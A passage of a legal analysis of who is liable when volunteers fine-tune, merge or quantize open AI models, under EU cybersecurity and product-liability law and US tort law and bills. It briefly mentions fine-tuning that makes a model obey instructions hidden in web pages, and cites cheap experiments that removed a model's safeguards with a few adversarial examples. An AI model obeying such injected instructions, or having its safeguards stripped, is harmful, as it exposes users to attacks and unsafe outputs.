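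As of 27 July, the EU had also not recognised a harmonised standard for any product category, so manufacturers could not rely on one as presumptive proof that a product complies. This may be the most discouraging part for a small seller of models, since the Act's general requirements do not explain what makes a model file secure.

### Whether a model community can be a steward

A steward has far fewer duties. SpringLex's *Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) reproduces Article 24, which requires a steward to document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, proper handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting. A steward's reporting duties depend on the help it gives. Under the draft, an organisation that only manages a project's brand, events or donations does not have to report anything. One that runs the project's servers must report severe incidents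 on them, and one that supplies engineers must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities.

Only a legal person can be a steward, so neither Ben nor a chat group of twenty volunteers who merge models can be one, however well organised the group is. If the volunteers registered an association, it could qualify by systematically supporting particular models that companies build into their products and by keeping those models viable. Under Recital 19, regular funding or contributions from such companies are a sign that the software is meant for commercial use. It would still be unclear whether weights are software, but the association could be a steward of its loading scripts either way.

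The Hub resembles a steward in that it hosts models, and Recital 19 lists "the hosting of source code or software" among the forms of sustained support. But a steward must also ensure the viability of specific products, and under the draft a foundation can be the steward of one project while having no duties for others that it hosts. A site that stores millions of uploaded models doesn't ensure the viability of any particular one in this sense. If the Hub wrote and maintained a free program for loading models, and companies built that program into their products, the Hub would probably be its steward.

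### When changing a model makes someone its manufacturer

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it on the market becomes its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes the purpose for which the product was assessed. Both conditions must be met, so a fine-tuner could make a model much less secure without becoming its manufacturer, as long as they give the result away.

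The draft's worked examples come from ordinary software, so lawyers have to apply them to AI models by analogy. The draft suggests asking whether a change gives attackers new ways in, makes new kinds of attack possible, or alters the likelihood or impact of the attacks already considered. The size of the change does not matter, so adding a "remember me" button to a login page is a substantial modification if it stores credentials on the device and the maker never assessed that risk.

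| Change to a model already on the market | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for a friendlier tone | Probably not | Same purpose and same exposure to attack |
| Fine-tuning a chat model to run commands on the user's computer | Probably | The draft treats a display tool that gains control over machines as substantially modified |
| Fine-tuning that makes a model more likely to obey instructions hidden in web pages | Probably, if the model can act on them | Attacks become easier |
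| Merging with a model of unknown origin | Often | Nobody has assessed what the other parent brings |
| Quantizing for use with the same program | Probably not | No new code and no new purpose |
| Quantizing and adding a new loading program | Possibly | The new program may open a way in |

Merging two models may count as integration rather than modification. Orrick distinguishes the two. In integration, someone assembles components into a new product, and a merge is more like that than like an update. The distinction makes little difference, since an integrator who sells the result is also a manufacturer.

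If the Act covers Chloe's file, she is its manufacturer, even if quantization is too slight to count as a substantial modification. That term covers changes to a product after it has reached the market, and Ben's free merge never did, so Chloe is the first person to market anything. She is not a distributor either, because a distributor passes a product on "without affecting its properties", and rounding billions of weights affects them.

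Orrick reports that under the final guidance, a modifier's obligations cover only the modified parts if the change does not affect the security of the product as a whole. The March draft would have required anyone who substantially modified a product from before December 2027 to bring the whole product into compliance, but the final text dropped that requirement. The Cybersecurity Coalition also welcomed changes that make routine security fixes less likely to require heavy paperwork. So a company that sold a product with Ben's script in it could repair the hole without redoing its assessment.

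### Ben's script and the host that stores it

Ben's script is software that connects to a network to download the weights, but he does not share it commercially. He therefore has no duty under the Act to test the script, fix the hole or report an attack, even if criminals are using the hole to break into hundreds of machines. He may report an attack voluntarily.

The Hub has no duty over the script either. Under recital 20, "the sole act of hosting" products on an open repository does not make them available on the market. A repository becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software itself in the course of a commercial activity. In the draft's example, a developer posts a free library on a package repository with a donation link, and a manufacturer downloads it. Neither the developer nor the repository has any obligations. The Hub could become a distributor if it sold companies a selected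 catalogue of models that included Ben's bundle.

The duty arises when somebody builds the script into a paid product. Suppose a small firm sells a writing assistant that runs Ben's merge on the customer's laptop. The firm must exercise due diligence on the script, which can mean searching public databases for known holes, checking whether Ben issues security updates, or running extra tests. If it finds the hole, it must tell Ben, repair its own product and, where applicable, share the fix with him. If Ben ignores the message, the firm's customers would be safe, but people who download the bundle directly from his page would still have the hole.

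This is a defensible way to divide the work, because the firm earns money from the script and can afford to check it. Its weakness is that people who use models often download directly, and their only protection is Ben's goodwill or whatever scanning the Hub chooses to do.

### Compensation for a wrong answer

The Cyber Resilience Act deals with security flaws, not errors such as a wrong medicine dose, and it does not itself give injured people a claim for compensation. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products released on that day covered by neither the old rules nor the new ones until a correction in May 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products, but its application to software is much less certain. The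 analysis below assumes that everyone in the chain published after the change.

Liability under the Directive is strict, so claimants do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Compensation covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. A privacy violation is not enough by itself, so a woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake could claim only if she also suffered one of these kinds of damage, such as a recognised psychological illness. Other laws may compensate her for the violation.

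The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product however people obtain it. Its recitals mention AI systems by name and include software that runs in the cloud. The Directive therefore covers the Hub's demo, although the Cyber Resilience Act normally does not.

A defendant could object that the user was hurt by information. Under Recital 13, information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed bad health advice. The advice was to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when it should have been minutes. The Hub could argue that a wrong dose on a screen should be treated the same way.

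One can reply that the demo produced its answer by running, while the newspaper printed a fixed text. Recital 13 refers to software that causes damage "through its execution", and under recital 32 a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains responsible. This seems the better argument, but no court has yet applied the new Directive to a chatbot's advice.

Chloe could raise the same objection about her weights, since recital 16 excludes digital files "as such". But the definition of a component includes any intangible item integrated into a product, so weights inside a working demo qualify even if a weights file on its own is not a product.

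The user must then show a defect, meaning that the demo was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A court looks at foreseeable use, and people foreseeably ask chatbots about medicines. Chloe's version gave a dangerous dose in 15 of 100 tries in the invented test, which would be hard to defend. The lab's original did so in one of 100, and a court might or might not accept that as an error the public has to expect from such tools. A warning to consult a doctor would help the defendant but not settle the matter, because under recital 31 warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If the user ignored clear instructions on the medicine packet, the court could reduce the award for that carelessness.

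### The user's claim along the chain

The user would claim against the Hub first. If the Hub automatically attached its own chat box to Chloe's page, it is the manufacturer, because it developed the system and offered it under its own name. Offering the chat box for free does not exempt the Hub, since free supply in the course of business is still commercial. As manufacturer, it is also liable for defective components, including free ones it took from volunteers.

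If Chloe built the demo and the Hub only lent the processors, the Hub is closer to an intermediary. Article 8 then makes a platform liable only if it lets consumers make contracts with traders online and presents the product so that an average consumer would think it came from the platform or from a trader under its control. Even then, the platform can avoid liability by naming a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the user's request. A site that knows its uploaders only by username could easily miss that deadline. But the rule may not apply to a hub for free models, because consumers may not be making contracts with traders there. The hosting exemption may also protect the Hub from claims over files it merely stores.

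Chloe is the next possible defendant. If her paid early access makes her supply commercial, she is the manufacturer of her file and is liable for all its defects, including those she inherited. A negligence case would be less harsh on her, because her quantization accounted for only 3 of the 15 dangerous answers. Article 13 of the Directive does not reduce her liability when someone else's act also contributed to the damage.

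The defence for people who modify a product is unlikely to help Chloe. It excuses them if the defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect, as when a mechanic changes a car's radio and the brakes later fail. Quantization rounds practically every weight, so it leaves no part of the model untouched. The defence may not even be open to her, since it covers only people who modify a product already on the market, and Ben's merge was never on the market.

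That rule on modifiers matters more when the original is commercial. If the lab sold its model and a company fine-tuned it and sold the result, the company would count as the manufacturer of the new version, provided its change was substantial under the relevant safety rules. Where those rules set no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the lab's risk assessment did not foresee, and must create or increase a hazard. A fine-tune that turned a general chatbot into a medicine adviser would probably meet both conditions. No compute threshold applies, so an hour of training could be enough.

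Ana and Ben are not liable under the Directive, because they supplied open-source software outside the course of a commercial activity. If Chloe compensates the user, she cannot use the Directive to recover the money from Ben, because Article 14 only allows recovery from others who are liable under the same rules. Any claim she has against him would depend on national law and on the disclaimer in his licence.

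The lab's liability is less clear. The Directive does not cover the lab if it published the model under an open licence with no commercial purpose. If it published the weights to win customers for a paid service, a court could find the supply commercial. The lab could then argue that the defect arose when Ben merged the models, because Ana's version was nearly as safe as the original.

A court probably won't hold a lab responsible for every derivative of its model just because the lab released it under an open licence. The argument for responsibility is that, under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer remains responsible for modifications within its control, including those by others that it "authorises or consents to", and an open licence permits everyone to modify the model. But under the recitals, merely making an integration technically possible, or failing to prohibit it,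 is not consent. Treating the licence as consent would also leave the separate rule for outside modifiers with almost no application to open software. A lab that reviewed and promoted a particular derivative would be more exposed.

How the user came to the model therefore decides a great deal:

| Where the user got the answer | Who is probably strictly liable |
|---|---|
| The Hub's own chat box on Chloe's page | The Hub, and Chloe for the defective component |
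| A demo that Chloe built to promote her paid files | Chloe |
| A paid health app built on Ben's free merge | The company that sells the app |
| A hobbyist's free, open-source demo of Ben's merge | Probably nobody, if the Hub is only an intermediary |
| Ben's merge on the user's own laptop | Probably nobody |

In the first row, the user can claim the whole sum from either defendant. The Hub is the obvious choice because it has more money, and it could then ask Chloe for a share. The Directive recognises contract terms in which a business gives up its right to claim a share from a software supplier with fewer than fifty staff and a modest turnover. Chloe should ask for such a term if a company wants to build her file into a product.

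None of these defendants can use a licence or terms of service to limit what they owe the injured person. The injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. That period can therefore start later if the uploader is anonymous, but the claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

### Proving it

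The Directive makes it easier for the user to prove a claim because the defendants hold most of the evidence. Once the user has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant material. This can include new documents the defendant has to compile, such as a table of which version of the model ran on which day. If the defendant fails to disclose the material, the court must presume that the product was defective.

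Two further presumptions are relevant to the overdose. Where a product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, the court presumes the causal link. An overdose is the kind of damage one would expect from advice to take too much. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the user need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and under it claimants need not explain how an AI system works inside. Defendants can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the demo's logs contain a correct answer.

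The Directive's disclosure duty binds only the parties to the case, and the Directive leaves evidence from third parties to national law. If the user sues only Chloe, the Directive gives the user no right to the Hub's logs, which may be the only record of the conversation. This is another reason to sue the Hub too, if there is an arguable claim against it.

Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules designed to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The Cyber Resilience Act can supply those rules. A breach of the Act would not help the person who took the overdose, because the Act is not designed to prevent that kind of harm. It could help a customer whose family photographs were wiped by an attacker using Ben's script inside the paid writing assistant. Once the Act's full duties apply, the customer could rely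 on the firm's breach of them, and the court would presume that the product was defective.

### Negligence when the Directive does not apply

The open-source exclusion does not protect volunteers from other claims. Article 2(4) preserves rights under national law that rest on grounds other than a product's defectiveness, the main one being negligence. Section 823 of the German Civil Code, for example, requires a person who negligently injures someone's body or health to pay compensation, and Article 1241 of the French Civil Code makes people answer for damage caused by their carelessness. Neither provision depends on whether the defendant was in business. In its draft guidance, the Commission makes a similar point about code, which is not itself a product under the Directive but can still give rise to liability under national law.

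The user would have to prove that Ben was careless, which depends on what he knew and did. Courts are unlikely to expect a hobbyist to run the medical tests that a pharmaceutical company would. Ben has a reasonable defence if he never advertised the merge for medical use and stated on its model card that he had not tested it for accuracy. Warnings help him more here than they would help a manufacturer under the Directive. The claim would be much stronger if three people had written to him about dangerous doses and he had left the model up without adding a note. A claim over the script would also be much stronger if somebody had shown him the hole in it.

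Causation is the other obstacle. In the invented test, the merge accounted for 67% of the dangerous answers, which is enough for a court that requires proof only on the balance of probabilities. But according to the recitals, national law "often calls for a high degree of probability", and 67% may fall short of that. The Directive's presumptions do not carry over, so the user faces the heavier burden against the people who are hardest to find and whose records are likely to be the least complete.

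The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, published in September 2022, was meant to help with part of this in claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. They could also have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and the AI system's output, once the claimant had proved the fault and shown that it probably influenced the output. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only where the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

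Because of the withdrawal, each country's own rules determine how hard it is for an injured user to prove a volunteer's negligence. Even under the proposal, the user would have had to prove that Ben was careless, and Ben would have been no more able to pay damages. But the proposal's presumption could have made up the difference between 67% and a higher standard of proof. It would also have covered harms that the Product Liability Directive does not cover by itself, such as discrimination by a hiring tool.

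### Victims without a solvent defendant

Critics of the open-source exclusion can point to the last two rows of the table. A person who follows a wrong dose from a free model on a laptop has the same injury as one who used a paid app, but can claim only against volunteers and must prove fault. A serious injury can cost hundreds of thousands of euros, and Ben may have no savings or insurance, so even a successful claim may recover very little.

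The usual reply is that a commercial integrator is nearly always involved. Most people use AI through an app, a website or a device, and the company behind it is strictly liable for the free components inside. Making that company pay is practical because it chose the component, could have tested it, and can spread the cost over its customers or insure against it. Holding Ben strictly liable as well would add hardly any money for compensation and might persuade him to stop publishing.

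This reply works well for paid products and for demos that the Hub offers as its own, but not for models that people run at home, which Chloe's quantizing was meant entirely to make possible. These users deliberately download and install a model from a stranger, so it is easier to accept that they carry some of the risk. That argument is much weaker for a relative or patient who never chose to use the model but follows advice someone else got from it. The reply also fails when the integrator is a small firm that has gone bankrupt.

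Article 8(5) of the Product Liability Directive allows, but does not require, member states to use or create compensation schemes for victims when nobody is liable or the liable business is insolvent. These schemes should preferably not use public money.

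## Liability under US law and US proposals

If the person who took the overdose lived in California, they would sue mainly under that state's tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury. Courts often follow the *Restatements*, summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and scholars. Tort law has no special exclusion for free or open-source software, so a volunteer can lose a negligence case, though strict liability for defective products usually applies only to people in business.

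### Negligence

Most states require anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm to take reasonable care, whether or not they are paid. Under section 388 of the second *Restatement*, a person who supplies a thing they have reason to know is dangerous must take reasonable care to warn its likely users, even if they gave it away. The section was written for physical objects, so a court would have to extend it to a file. If it did, ignoring complaints about dangerous doses would weaken Ben's defence, as it would in Europe.

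Judges sometimes assess carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a person is careless for skipping a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that testing the merge on a hundred medicine questions would cost Ben 50 dollars in time and computing, and that an overdose causes a loss of 500,000 dollars. Skipping the test is then careless if testing would have cut the chance of an overdose by more than one in 10,000. With 20 downloads the reduction is probably smaller, but with 100,000 it could easily be larger. Courts rarely put real numbers into the formula, but it shows why a popular model calls for more care than an obscure one.

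Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "modified" covers fine-tuners and probably model mergers. They can still argue that their change did not cause the injury or that nobody could have foreseen the injury.

A fine-tuner can find it harder than the lab to deny that a harm was foreseeable. Williams and colleagues point out that the risks of a modification may be easier to foresee when it adapts a model to a particular field. For example, someone who trains a model on medical forum posts should expect questions about doses. Williams and colleagues also warn that claimants know much less than developers about how a model works, which makes carelessness hard to prove, and that tort doctrine tends to develop slowly.

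### Whether a free model is a product and a hobbyist a seller

Strict product liability applies only to products. The third *Restatement* defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially, and includes other items that are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, but suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one.

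The most important ruling on chatbots so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on the Character.AI app and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her product liability claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its messages. She also allowed a claim against Google as the supplier of a component. The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury heard the case or an appeals court reviewed the ruling. The law firm Leake & Andersson calls the future of such claims uncertain in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

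A wrong dose falls close to the line the judge drew. The user would argue that the demo's design was defective because it gave dangerous answers in 15 of 100 tries and had no filter for medical questions. The defendant would reply that words caused the injury, as in *Winter*. As under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the user has a stronger argument against whoever built the demo than against someone who posted only a weights file.

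The defendant must also be in the business of selling or otherwise distributing such products. They need not charge for them, so a company that hands out free samples can be strictly liable. But the second *Restatement* excludes occasional sellers, giving the example of someone who once sells a neighbour a jar of jam. Ben resembles a person who gives jam away. Chloe looks more like a small shop because she takes regular payments for a stream of compressed models. Ana falls between them because she publishes regularly and accepts donations but sells nothing.

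### Changes and misuse by other people

Base developers argue that someone else changed their model after release. New York's highest court has considered the same argument in cases about machinery. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable because someone else had substantially altered the machine. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a shop had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and the court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of a foreseeable alteration.

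By analogy, the lab has a strong defence against a claim that its design was defective, because the jump in dangerous answers came with Ben's merge. Its defence is weaker against a claim that it should have warned people that merging can make a model less accurate. Some other states hold manufacturers responsible for foreseeable alterations more readily than New York does.

A lab can't plausibly claim that it didn't foresee the removal of safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers removed them by fine-tuning, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes one that needed only ten adversarial examples and cost less than 20 cents. But the ease of removal also helps the lab. In many states, a claimant who alleges a defective design must show a reasonable alternative, and Gomes cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that current protections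 against tampering are insufficient. If no robust safeguard exists, the main alternatives are to filter dangerous material out of the training data or to withhold the weights. A jury might consider filtering reasonable, but courts would probably hesitate to require withholding, because that would treat an entire way of publishing software as a defect.

A third person's deliberate misuse can break the causal chain, but usually not when the risk of that misuse is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, an uploader who advertised as useful for fraud a model whose safeguards had been removed would struggle to argue that only the fraudster was responsible.

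### The user's claim in court

The user knows only the Hub's name at first. US procedure lets a claimant sue unnamed "Doe" defendants and then subpoena documents from third parties, so the user could obtain the conversation log and the uploaders' account details even without a claim against the Hub. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, only the parties to the case have a duty to disclose evidence.

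If the Hub built the chat box and ran it under its own brand, it is the obvious defendant in both negligence and product liability. It might invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for content that others supply. If Chloe built the demo as part of her paid business, a court could treat her as a seller. She would then be liable for the defects she inherited from Ben and for the few dangerous answers that quantization added.

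The user's claim against Ben would have to be for negligence. Causation is less of an obstacle than it could be in Europe, because the merge accounts for two thirds of the dangerous answers. It is harder to show that a reasonable hobbyist would have tested for wrong doses or warned about them. Ana's fine-tuning added one dangerous answer in 100, so a claim against her would probably fail on causation.

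The lab's model gave the dangerous dose only once in 100 tries. The user would have to persuade a jury that even this rate was unreasonable and that the lab's model, rather than the merge, was a cause of the injury, which looks difficult.

If several defendants lose, California makes each careless one liable for all the economic loss, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only for their own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. Suppose a jury awards $300,000 for economic loss and $200,000 for pain and suffering, and puts 60% of the fault on Ben and 40% on Chloe. If Chloe has no money, the user can claim the full $300,000 plus 60% of the $200,000 from Ben. Ben could then owe $420,000, or 84% of the award, even if he is an unpaid volunteer.

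Volunteers abroad have some protection in practice, because a state court normally can't hear a case against a foreigner who has no deliberate connection with that state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that New Jersey courts could not hear a worker's claim against the British maker of the machine that injured him. If Ana lives in Spain and posts to a site that anyone can read, she can make a similar argument, but a volunteer in Ohio sued by an Ohio resident cannot. Even volunteers who win usually pay their own lawyers, since American courts rarely order the loser to do so.

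### Ana as volunteer, sponsored developer or seller

If the tests had traced the jump in dangerous answers to Ana's fine-tuning and a US court could hear the case, how she funds her work would affect the claim.

As an unpaid volunteer, she would face only negligence claims. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 would not help her, because it protects people who volunteer for a non-profit organisation or a government body, and she works alone. If she joined a non-profit that published the models, the Act would protect her from claims of ordinary negligence, but not gross negligence, as long as she received no more than 500 dollars a year beyond her expenses. The donations she receives exceed her costs by 1,200 euros a year, so she would lose this protection if the surplus counted as compensation.

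Ana's liability changes little if a sponsor only lends her computers. If the sponsor directs her work closely enough that a court regards her as its employee, it becomes liable for her carelessness on the job. She remains liable, but the user can also sue a wealthier defendant.

If Ana sells access, she is more likely to be treated as a seller subject to strict liability. Any promise in her advertising, such as "reliable on medical questions", can also become a warranty, which she breaches if the promise is false. American home insurance often covers accidental injury to others but typically excludes business activities, so she could lose her cover just as her legal risk increases.

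### Frontier laws and their thresholds

Negligence law has no size threshold, but the best-known American AI safety laws apply only above very high ones. This approach began with California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against mass casualties and similar disasters. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of the result. Otherwise, the modified model would have remained a "derivative", and the original developer's duties would have extended to it.

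Supporters saw this as sensible because the lab had the money and knowledge to test for dangerous modifications before release. Open-source developers objected that no lab can foresee what thousands of strangers will do with its model, so the rule would discourage publication. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might prove as dangerous.

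California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, imposes much lighter requirements. Frontier developers must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Only the state attorney general can seek fines, which can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would align it with California's law, takes the same approach. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Illinois has also passed a frontier safety bill.

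Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. LegiScan's bill tracker, *US HB9925* (2026), lists no step beyond the bill's referral to House committees that month. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's tracker, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed its status as introduced. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

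| Law or bill | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Training: over 10^26 FLOP and 100 million dollars. Fine-tuning a covered model: at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over 10 million dollars | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning; more duties above 500 million dollars of annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
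| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning; more duties above 50 million dollars of revenue and 1 billion of AI spending over three years, and most above 5 billion and 10 billion | Introduced in July 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | None | Introduced in September 2025 |
| State negligence law | None | In force |

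Ana's fine-tuning took 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, about 12 million times less than SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuners and 42 million times less than the 10^26 threshold for frontier developers. It cost about three euros, while SB 1047's minimum is $10 million. Ben's merge took about 2.4 × 10^10 operations, some four million billion times less than 10^26. Even if an authority counted all his tests of different mixtures, his total would be six million times below that threshold. Chloe's quantization took as little compute as the merge itself. The lab is not a frontier developer either, since it used 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold.

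The result is less clear for a volunteer who starts from a much larger model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". SB 53 has nearly the same wording. If Ana spent three euros fine-tuning an open-weight model that had taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the original run counted towards her total, she would have trained a frontier model. Under the federal bill she could then face penalties of up to a million dollars per violation per day. The better reading is that a developer counts only its own computing, because otherwise the threshold would hardly limit who is covered. SB 1047 avoided this doubt by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuners.

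Such thresholds suit laws about the capabilities of the most powerful models, but they miss dangerous changes that take almost no computing. Gomes finds the same weakness in the EU's compute rules. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so they could not use that power to cover small modifiers.

### When an emergency order reaches a copy

The federal bill mentions community modifications in one provision. It would let the commerce secretary order the suspension or restriction of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Unless the order provides otherwise, it would also apply to copies changed by fine-tuning, quantization, pruning (removing weights) or merging.

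An order would cover the copies but not everyone who holds one. It would bind the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. If Chloe had quantized the model on her own initiative, she could argue that she was not acting in concert with anyone. If the lab asked her to keep distributing her version after the order, she would be bound. Violations could cost 10 million dollars a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison. Excluding independent uploaders protects volunteers from penalties they might not expect, but an order could then leave thousands of copies in circulation.

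### The AI LEAD Act's rule on modifiers

The AI LEAD Act would matter far more to people like Ana. The bill applies to any "person", including individuals and unincorporated groups, although its supporters describe it as "holding companies accountable for their choices" in the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *AI LEAD Act*. It has no exemption for free releases or open-source models. It covers software and "data systems" that use machine learning, which would make it hard to argue that a weights file is not a product.

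Under the bill, a developer would be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even after taking "all possible care". Developers include anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered product for their own use or for others, and design includes fine-tuning and choosing training data. Ana would almost certainly be a developer. Ben probably would be too, since he produced a new set of weights, and Chloe's position is only slightly less clear.

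Under the bill, a deployer (someone who uses or operates an AI system) would be liable as a developer after making a "substantial modification". A change qualifies if the original developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate it and it alters the system's purpose, function, design or intended use. A change that only reduces risk does not count.

The first condition has an odd effect on open models. The lab's licence lets anyone modify the model, so Ben's merge was authorised and cannot be a substantial modification. The lab therefore could not use the bill's defence for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, though the user would still have to prove that the lab's own version was defective and helped cause the injury. The outcome would change if the licence banned medical use, because turning the model into a medicine adviser would then be unauthorised. Labs would therefore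 have a reason to add many more restrictions to their licences, even ones they did not mean to enforce.

Under the bill, a user could also hold the deployer liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise out of reach. Ana, Ben and Chloe may well be out of reach, and the Hub, which operates the demo, would probably count as a deployer. If held liable, the Hub could try to recover the money from the three. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2025), in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, notes that deployers could ask for dismissal if the developer is available and solvent. A hub that ran demos of volunteers' models could seldom meet that condition.

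Three other provisions would be hard on volunteers:

- Terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, which would undo much of the usual "as is" disclaimer.
- A foreign developer would have to appoint an agent who is a permanent resident of the United States before making a model available there. If Ana lives in Spain, she would need one for a free upload.
- The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even over a model that somebody posted years earlier.

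Other proposals have used narrower definitions. Maryland's 2025 *Senate Bill 936* treated people "doing business in the state" as developers if they intentionally and substantially modified a high-risk system. The business requirement would probably have excluded Ben, and the limit to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, would have excluded most general chatbots.

### Whether federal law should override the states

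Supporters of a single national standard have tried to limit state AI laws through legislation and executive action. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so only Congress or the courts could displace those laws.

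Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. But DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes that the draft exempted state laws of general applicability. Ordinary negligence claims would therefore probably have survived.

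*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but argued that its sweeping override of state law made it harmful on balance. The FRONTIER Act would override much less. States could no longer impose new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but they could still enforce general laws, regulate the use of AI and protect minors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the override is aimed at closely related frontier laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, welcomed the narrower wording in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

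The case for one national standard is especially strong for community models. An upload reaches all fifty states at once, and a volunteer cannot track fifty sets of rules. A company can hire lawyers to do so, which gives it an advantage over hobbyists. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) also says that the sponsors' requirements depend on a developer's size.

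Opponents can answer that states have so far done most of the regulating. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes them as laboratories trying out different approaches. The bill's wording also creates a gap, because its federal duties start at 10^26 FLOP but its definition of the AI developers whom states may not regulate has no minimum size. For example, a state could not adopt a catastrophic-risk rule requiring people who strip the safeguards from a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP to report it, and no federal rule would apply instead. A simple amendment could limit the override to developers who have federal duties.

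None of these frontier bills would change the overdose case much, because state negligence and product liability law would remain. The AI LEAD Act would also keep that law and add a federal claim. It would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could still set stronger protections. Its chances may depend on the next Congress. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the Democrats, who will take control in January, want action on AI. One senator has proposed a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

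### Strict liability for open releases

Supporters of strict liability argue that the injured person is the one least able to prevent the harm or prove carelessness. A developer chooses the training data, can test the model before release and cannot recall it afterwards. Negligence law mostly affects how carefully developers publish a model. If they had to pay for injuries whether or not they were careless, they would also have to consider whether to publish it at all.

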